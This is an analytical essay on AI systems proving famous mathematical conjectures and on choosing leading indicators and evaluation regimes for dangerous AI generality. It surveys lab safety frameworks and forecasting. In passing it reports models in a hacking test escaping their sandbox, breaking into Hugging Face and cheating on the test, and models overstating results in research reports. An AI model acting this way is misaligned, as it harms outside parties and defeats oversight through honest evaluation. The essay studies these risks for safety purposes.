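One of the papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, for many optimisation problems, almost certainly no fast program can do even slightly better than a standard approximation method. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She thought the paper was too badly written for anyone to read without AI help, and that its citations were often irrelevant. But she also found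 that the proof relied on a "completely new bizarre code", unlike the constructions people had been trying. Such a proof is hard to explain as a copy of something in the training data.

Other results were less original. The model also proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The paper on this proof describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Mathematicians had not expected anyone to prove such a strong partial result without also proving the full hypothesis.

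### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow, and a formula predicts roughly how many there are below any number x. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a limit on how far wrong this formula can be. Leaving out smaller factors, the limits are

- after the October result: error of at most about x^(7/8)
- after the Riemann hypothesis: error of at most about x^(1/2)

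For x = 10¹⁶, the October limit is about 10¹⁴, which is more than a third of the number of primes up to x. The Riemann limit is about 10⁸, a million times smaller.

Alpöge announced the proof on November 20. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length. He says he had seen that two very different ideas could work together in a simplified problem, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real one. Claude then made dozens of suggestions that amazed him. The timeline in his statement begins with one of OpenAI's results on October 6 and ends on November 16, so the last stage took about six weeks and started from mathematics generated by another company's AI.

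He released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines of it, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked it within a day:

1. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
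2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same proof.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Michael Rubinstein describes his own check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). He also confirmed that the code proves a more general version, which covers a family of functions related to Riemann's. Understanding the proof has been slower than checking it. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's AI-assisted guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 statements it did not prove.

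Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the Riemann proof, unlike other recent results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. It shows how far a model can go with an expert. Most of the October results came from a single prompt, so the October release is better evidence of what a model can do alone.

### A canary for dangerous AI

Forecasters had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035 only a week before Alpöge announced one. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He argued roughly as follows:

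1. When AI solves some famous problems, they may just be the ones that happen to be easy for AI.
2. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign.
3. So this success can't be explained by picking out easy problems afterwards.
4. The methods behind it should work on anything with a definite test.
5. Making better AI has definite tests, so AI may soon become very good at that too.

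The first three steps are sound. OpenAI's 372 problems are the successes from a list of 4,000, whereas people chose the Riemann hypothesis decades ago. The fourth step is a prediction that the methods will transfer, which the proof alone doesn't establish.

The canary comparison is compatible with Yudkowsky's 2021 claim that an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis without being able to design molecular machines. In that comparison, success in mathematics is a warning of the danger, not the danger itself. He now fears that the same methods will produce an AI that can design such machines.

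Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that leaps in AI research will probably follow soon, but is more hopeful because AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the real world. Companies were training their models for both, and Snider considers this order lucky because it is the safer one. The order also fits Ngo's forecast that AI would become superhuman at proving theorems while it was still far from general.

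### Marcus's two possibilities

The day after OpenAI's October release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system might be a real step towards general AI, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data, with "no generality whatsoever". He thought nobody outside OpenAI could tell which, because the company had not explained its procedure, the system's design, its training or how often it failed.

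OpenAI has answered only part of this. Leech and colleagues' figure of about 4,000 problems gives a rough failure rate. The company published its prompts for ten of the proofs, along with short summaries of the model's attempts. It called the system an "internal frontier model" and said that the quasi-Riemann result did not come from its standard procedure. It did not describe how it trained the model, which an outsider would most need to know to judge whether the skill is likely to spread.

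Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the papers came with a complete Lean proof, and that OpenAI soon removed three because of a sign error. Lean would have caught such an error, so the model probably produced many of its proofs without a final check in Lean. OpenAI may still have used Lean to train it.

Marcus's two possibilities could also both be true. A company could use Lean cleverly to train a model, and some of the resulting skill could still carry over to other fields. In the experiments on smaller models, training on mathematics usually helped with coding and science but did little for law or medicine.

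The astrophysicist Adam Frank's view is close to Marcus's second possibility. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026), he compares mathematics to chess because both have formal rules that a machine can apply step by step. He argues that other sciences need experiments, and that a scientist has to know something exists before trying to explain it. Frank is right that reasoning cannot replace a surprising measurement, but his comparison with chess is weaker. Deep Blue's makers supplied almost all of its chess knowledge, whereas the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture relied on a construction that was new to a leading expert.

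Many mathematicians objected on different grounds. An open letter that Frank quotes argues that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers could harm the subject. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results checked in Lean, but that his belief is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself. Aaronson agrees that human understanding should stay at the centre of mathematics, but rejects the idea that companies should leave open problems to people.

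These complaints bear on Marcus's question because mathematics also includes work that is hard to check, such as explaining an idea, choosing relevant citations and deciding which problems matter. OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture but explained the proof badly. This may be because OpenAI didn't train it to write clearly, which would support the view that each skill needs its own training.

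### Research that is harder to check

Three studies from the same months tested AI systems on AI research, the field that matters most for Yudkowsky's argument. The most encouraging, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, reports that agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% seven months earlier. But these were separate tasks that employees had chosen to hand over, and completing them doesn't require deciding what is worth studying.

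In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem, and they already knew of the human method.

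In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but Epoch AI also found competent engineering and poor judgement when it gave models its own staff's work.

Epoch's result is the hardest to reconcile with Yudkowsky's fourth step. Researchers have a definite test for a training method, since they can train a model with it and measure the improvement, yet both models did badly. The speed and reliability of checking may explain this. Lean can check a proof quickly and reliably, so a model can practise on enormous numbers of problems. Each test of a training method takes a training run, and the result may be partly luck. If so, AI will improve fastest at tasks with quick,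 exact tests, and more slowly at tasks whose tests are slow or inexact.

None of these three studies tested the unreleased model behind the October proofs, which may be much better at AI research than the models they tested. But Sol, which had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, achieved only 15% of the gain from a method that people had recently invented. For Sol at least, solving a famous problem was a poor guide to its ability to do AI research.

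OpenAI and Anthropic could learn more by giving their best mathematical models Epoch's task and comparing the results with a human method too recent to be in the training data. A score close to the human method's would support Yudkowsky's fourth step, while one near Sol's would suggest that even the ability to prove major theorems doesn't yet carry over to inventing better ways to train AI.

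## Choosing leading indicators of dangerous generality

The Riemann hypothesis, which Yudkowsky described as a canary in the coal mine, had some qualities of a good warning sign. People had named it as an indicator long in advance, and nobody could fake a proof that Lean's checkers accept. But it gave almost no warning, since forecasters had thought a proof was still years away.

A leading indicator of dangerous generality is a measurement that changes early enough to leave time to act before that generality appears. Several candidates rely on scores across many tasks rising together, because the scores we have can then give some evidence about dangerous skills we haven't measured. Other candidates test whether a system's skills transfer to unfamiliar tasks.

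### What a good indicator needs

The amount of lead time people need depends on what they plan to do with it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the higher of two danger levels in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then began monitoring all use of Astra with software. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that further tests confirmed the result by September 1. Those 25 days were enough for a company to tighten its own controls, but a government that needed to pass a law would have wanted much longer.

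The warning also came after the first harm. OpenAI had disclosed in July that models taking an internal test of hacking skill had escaped their isolated environment, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and taken information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the incident in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. OpenAI had not yet placed any model at the Critical level.

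An indicator should measure something that helps cause the harm, not something that merely tends to accompany it. CSIS cites two biology studies that show the difference. In one, non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 34% of the AI group would have.) In the other, 153 people attempted multi-stage laboratory work, and access to mid-2025 AI models did not significantly change how many completed it. Anyone who had judged people's laboratory ability by the written plans would have overestimated the danger.

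Training for the test can raise some scores without making a model more general, as happened with small networks on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Secret or newly written tasks are harder to prepare for, although a company can still train on similar ones.

A benchmark also can't show which of two models is better if it is too easy or too hard for both. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older common-sense benchmark, while GPT-2 and its much weaker predecessor would both get zero on FrontierMath.

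Gains on tasks that nobody prepared the system for are stronger evidence of general ability, because special preparation can't explain them. When leading models started to beat the median player at Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game, that was better evidence than another win in a programming contest would have been.

All these requirements are hard to meet at once. The measurements closest to a harm, such as whether novices can complete dangerous laboratory work, tend to change last. Those that change early, such as how well a half-trained model predicts text, are weak evidence about any particular harm.

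### How often an alarm is right

An indicator can catch nearly every real case even though most of its alarms are false. Suppose 3 of every 20 jumps in a narrow ability come shortly before a large gain in breadth, and an indicator flags 90% of those three and 30% of the other 17. On average, it will give 2.7 correct alarms (3 × 0.9) and 5.1 false ones (17 × 0.3), so only about 35% of its alarms will be right.

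We could add a second, equally good indicator and act only when both give an alarm. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm on only 9% of the 17 ordinary jumps, and 61% of the joint alarms are right. But the pair misses 19% of the real cases, compared with 10% for a single indicator.

The improvement mostly disappears if the indicators tend to give false alarms at the same time. In the last column of the table, the second indicator also gives an alarm in 95% of the cases where the first indicator's alarm is correct and 80% of the cases where it is false.

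| Out of 20 jumps | One indicator | Two with independent errors | Two that misfire together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| False alarms | 5.1 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 35% | 61% | 39% |

Any two good indicators will rise together when models are about to become more general, but they are less useful as separate warnings if they also rise together for other reasons. If a company spends more on coding, science and law in the same year, its models' scores in all three may go up, even if the models have become no better at anything else. It would be a mistake to count these gains as three separate warnings, because they all came from the same increase in spending.

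Epoch's composite index and METR's time horizon may have this problem. Ho and colleagues found that the index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Progress also appears to have sped up in 2024 on both measures. The index began rising 1.95 times as fast, and the time horizon began doubling about every four months instead of every seven, or 1.75 times as fast.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that both lines may reflect a flaw in measurement, even though they look like independent evidence of the same event. People design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so a change in how they choose tasks could bend both lines. A better pair of indicators would share fewer sources of error. For example, flaws in benchmarks would not affect a laboratory trial with human volunteers, or vice versa.

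### Looking for a break in the trend

Ho and colleagues also tested whether a composite index could reveal a sudden acceleration, such as one that AI might cause by taking over AI research. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the models that had the highest index scores when they came out.
2. Fit two straight lines to their scores over time, joined at whatever date fits best.
3. Divide the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one.
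4. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds a chosen limit, such as 2.

In tests on simulated data with moderate random noise, the method detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. Noise affected detection more than anything else, and an eightfold increase in noise made detection take about four times as long.

The method also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the conditions. If 3 of 20 periods contained a real acceleration, only 32% of the method's alarms would be right, even if it caught every one. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it with other evidence to decide what to investigate.

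On real scores, the best-fitting break was in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The ratio of the two slopes, 1.95, was just below the limit, so the method would not have raised an alarm. Yet someone who extended the old trend in September 2024 would have underestimated the next year's models. The most likely reason is the arrival of reasoning models. They came several months after the break, so the method seems to date a change only roughly.

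Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a similar test among its danger thresholds, for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at double the earlier rate, with automation as a plausible main cause. The earlier rate is the fastest progress over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

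A doubled rate takes time to observe, and AI may already be doing much of the research by then. Anthropic can act sooner if it expects a doubling, but then the threshold depends on its forecasts.

Double the rate of progress is also hard to define without a scale on which every step represents the same amount of ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that if ability rises in proportion to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. On Epoch's index, by contrast, progress looks like a fairly steady line. Anthropic instead illustrates its rule with computing power. If more computing and better algorithms together normally have the effect of multiplying computing power by 9 each year, double the rate would multiply it by 81.

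### Comparing the candidates

Other candidate indicators include uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI, and precursory capabilities, which are smaller skills that a system needs before it can do something dangerous.

| Candidate | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Composite index | Training for one test barely changes it, and new benchmarks give it room to rise | No direct link to any particular harm |
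| Task length | Measures how much a system can do without help | Too few long tasks for precise estimates |
| Unfamiliar tasks | Special preparation is a less likely explanation for success | Scores depend heavily on the set-up and can near the maximum within months |
| Uplift trials | Measure what people can actually do with AI | Slow, so the results describe older models |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Tracks a direct cause of faster progress | Only the companies have the figures |
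| Precursory capabilities | Can appear well before the harm they lead to | Testers must know which skills are necessary |

ARC-AGI-3 showed that a set of unfamiliar games can provide warning of increasingly broad ability only while models still do poorly on it, so someone has to keep making new sets.

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes that developers map the skills leading up to each serious danger, from basic ones to those just short of a "red line". Apollo, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, calls these "but for" skills, because the dangerous action would be impossible without them. A map based on the Hugging Face break-in, for example, might include finding an unknown flaw, gaining higher permissions and moving from one system to another, all of which the models had to do. Apollo wants developers to report each precursor to government AI safety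 institutes as soon as they find it, before releasing the model.

If a skill is necessary for a dangerous task, a model without that skill can't do the task, but a model with it may still be far from able to. Almost any cyberattack requires reading, for example, yet a model's ability to read is no cause for alarm. Skills that appear later in the progression toward a dangerous capability are stronger evidence of danger, but they leave less time to respond.

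It is hard to know which skills a dangerous capability requires. Just as Hofstadter wrongly thought that championship chess required general intelligence, a safety team could wrongly assume that an AI system must attack a network as a human expert would. The team would then be reassured that the system lacked a skill, even though the attack didn't require it.

### What companies would have to publish

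Most public indicators depend on companies releasing models or scores, which they do when it suits them. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model that a company withholds for six months could have a horizon about three times as long as that of the best public model.

In an interview that Mogensen and Stockton summarise in *Beyond benchmarks*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra proposes that companies publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, whether or not they release anything. She also wants them to run randomised trials of new AI tools on their own staff.

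Cotra would rather know what share of code changes AI both mostly writes and mostly reviews than what share of code it writes, the figure company leaders like to announce. If AI writes 95% of the code but people check every line, the work can go only as fast as they can read. Once AI does the checking too, human reading speed no longer limits the work. She also suggests tracking how much authority companies give AI over higher-level decisions.

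These measures are more closely linked to automated research than any benchmark is. But they can overstate an AI's ability. For example, a company might let AI review code to save money, even though the reviews are poor. Relying on those reviews would still be a good reason to worry about the company's safety.

Companies may not want to share such figures. A third party could publish an industry average, but Cotra thinks there are so few leading companies that people would guess whose numbers were whose. A government agency could collect the figures in confidence, as central banks collect information from other banks. Cotra doubts that a small agency could interpret unfamiliar evidence quickly enough or persuade the public to act on it. She compares this to governments trying to contain COVID-19 if nobody else had been able to see the data. Her case for publication is strongest for measures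 that researchers are still learning to interpret.

Cotra also recommends the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) for detailed predictions. The predictions cover six months to five years, and the organisers can check who was right.

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* scored 18 months of AI predictions and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

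Anyone using a panel of forecasters as an early warning should therefore expect its warnings to come late. A consistent error is easier to correct than a random one, and a run of results that beat the forecasts suggests that progress is faster than people think. But 18 months is a short record, and forecasters who have underestimated progress may overcorrect.

### How gaps in testing delay an alarm

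Tests for dangerous abilities can also raise the alarm late, or never, if there are too few of them at the right level. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this. In their example, danger runs from 0 to 10, AI advances by one unit in each period, and evaluators want to know when it passes level 5. If the tests have the same detection rate at every level, then

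chance that the tests have missed the crossing = e^(−detection rate × distance past the threshold)

The results below use a detection rate of 2 for thorough testing and 0.5 for sparse testing. When AI reaches level 6, thorough tests have a 14% chance of having missed the crossing, and sparse tests have a 61% chance. In the last two rows, the rate falls to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if evaluators lacked the resources to write harder tests.

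| Testing | Average delay when detected | Chance of never detecting the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough at every level | 0.5 periods | Almost none |
| Sparse at every level | 1.5 periods | Just under 10% |
| Thorough up to level 6, then very little | Just under 0.5 periods | About 10% |
| Sparse up to level 6, then very little | 1.27 periods | 40% |

The delay in the last row is shorter than in the second only because it excludes the 40% of cases where the tests never detect the crossing. If the danger threshold lies above the point where tests become sparse, the chance of missing the crossing rises above 80%, however thorough the easier tests are.

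Testing only for the worst dangers doesn't help. When Bova and colleagues moved most of the testing above level 6, the average delay grew by about one period, and evaluators had little idea how dangerous AI was before it reached that level. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the level of the current best systems and tests for more severe dangers.

The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that danger has a single dimension and that tests never give false alarms. Real tests do, and Bova and colleagues mention that people under pressure to meet a deadline may dismiss a true warning as a false positive. That is easier to justify when an indicator is wrong 65% of the time.

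### Cheap tests that trigger fuller ones

An alarm that is right 35% of the time justifies testing a model further, but not abandoning it. In the earlier example, about 8 of 20 cases would go on to fuller tests, and the indicator would miss 10% of the real cases. A first test that takes little effort should therefore catch as many real cases as possible, even if it raises many false alarms.

Leading developers use versions of this approach. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from an industry body, describes three kinds of test that developers often use in order of cost:

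1. They compare the new model with older ones on benchmarks. If it is clearly weaker than a model they already consider safe, they may stop there.
2. They test for bottlenecks, which are skills that experts think stand between an attacker and serious harm.
3. If no bottleneck remains, they simulate large parts of an attack and measure how much the model helps.

For the first step, the forum favours benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader abilities and still distinguish the best models.

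Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies light checks to successive versions of a model. Google looks at features such as the model's size and scores on general benchmarks, and may also run shortened versions of its danger tests. If a new version seems much more capable in ways that could undermine the existing case for safety, Google carries out a full assessment. It also sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level, designed to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. In simplified form,

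alert threshold = dangerous level − (expected progress per month × months until the next assessment)

If scores rise by 5 points a month and the next assessment is four months away, the alert should come at least 20 points below the dangerous level. If the rate of progress doubles, those 20 points give only two months' warning. Google says it may test more often or move its thresholds if progress makes the margin too small.

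OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also describes combining frequent automated tests with occasional expert-led "deep dives". With Astra, preliminary evidence led OpenAI to tighten controls before fuller tests confirmed the danger. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen security, and by mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. These steps followed both the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face break-in, so we can't tell what the early tests alone would have led to.

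Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is a still earlier signal because developers can measure it during training, before a model can follow instructions. A model that always gives the correct next word a 10% chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it 20% has a perplexity of 5. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model reaches a safety threshold. Falling perplexity is a good early sign of general improvement, but it doesn't show which skills have improved.

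Anthropic has come to rely more on judgement. Its 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out a preliminary assessment followed by a comprehensive one. Under the 2026 policy, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed. It allows itself 30 days to do this after concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. That may be honest about the state of the science, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell when the company should have acted.

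METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers some way behind the leaders, sets specific conditions for relying on cheap tests. A developer can do so only while its models score below set limits on both general and danger-related benchmarks, and only if it has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data. Otherwise, it must run fuller tests and repeat them at least every six months, and whenever a model uses at least four times as much effective computing power as the last one tested. The template leaves each developer to choose the limits, so its value depends on how cautiously they are set.

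All these procedures work best when ability grows gradually. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher biology threshold, which covers help with developing novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

His doubt is reasonable because a danger test measures what a model can do now, so it can warn about the next model only if the two are not too different. If Google sets an alert 20 points below the dangerous level and the next model gains 30 points, it could pass both levels at once. Testing during training would help, because developers could discover the jump before they finished the model or gave it to anyone. It would be safer still to have safeguards ready before any test suggests they are needed.

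### Harm that needs no generality

One objection is that measuring breadth is a distraction, because a system can cause severe harm with one skill. CSIS partly supports this objection, since it considers an ability dangerous if it weakens a barrier between a particular person or group and a particular harm. A state laboratory may already have all but one of the necessary resources, while a novice may lack materials, equipment and practical skill that advice cannot replace.

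A specialised system can supply a missing step toward a dangerous capability. In August 2026 researchers reported using language models trained on genomes to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked. These viruses don't attack people, and the work required experts and a well-equipped laboratory. But nobody could have told from a measure of general ability that the models could do this.

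The objection is a good reason not to rely on breadth alone, but tests for specific harms cover only the routes to harm that somebody has thought of. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding security flaws was a by-product of its training. An unexpected rise in general ability is a reason to look for such by-products, including in areas where earlier models were harmless. Breadth also lets a system combine skills, so it can carry out a whole attack instead of helping with one step.

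Developers need to measure a system's ability at AI research directly, however narrow the system seems, because a system that did nothing except improve AI training methods could still produce successors that were dangerous in many ways. The same applies to models trained on biological data, which METR's template subjects to fuller testing even if their general scores are low.
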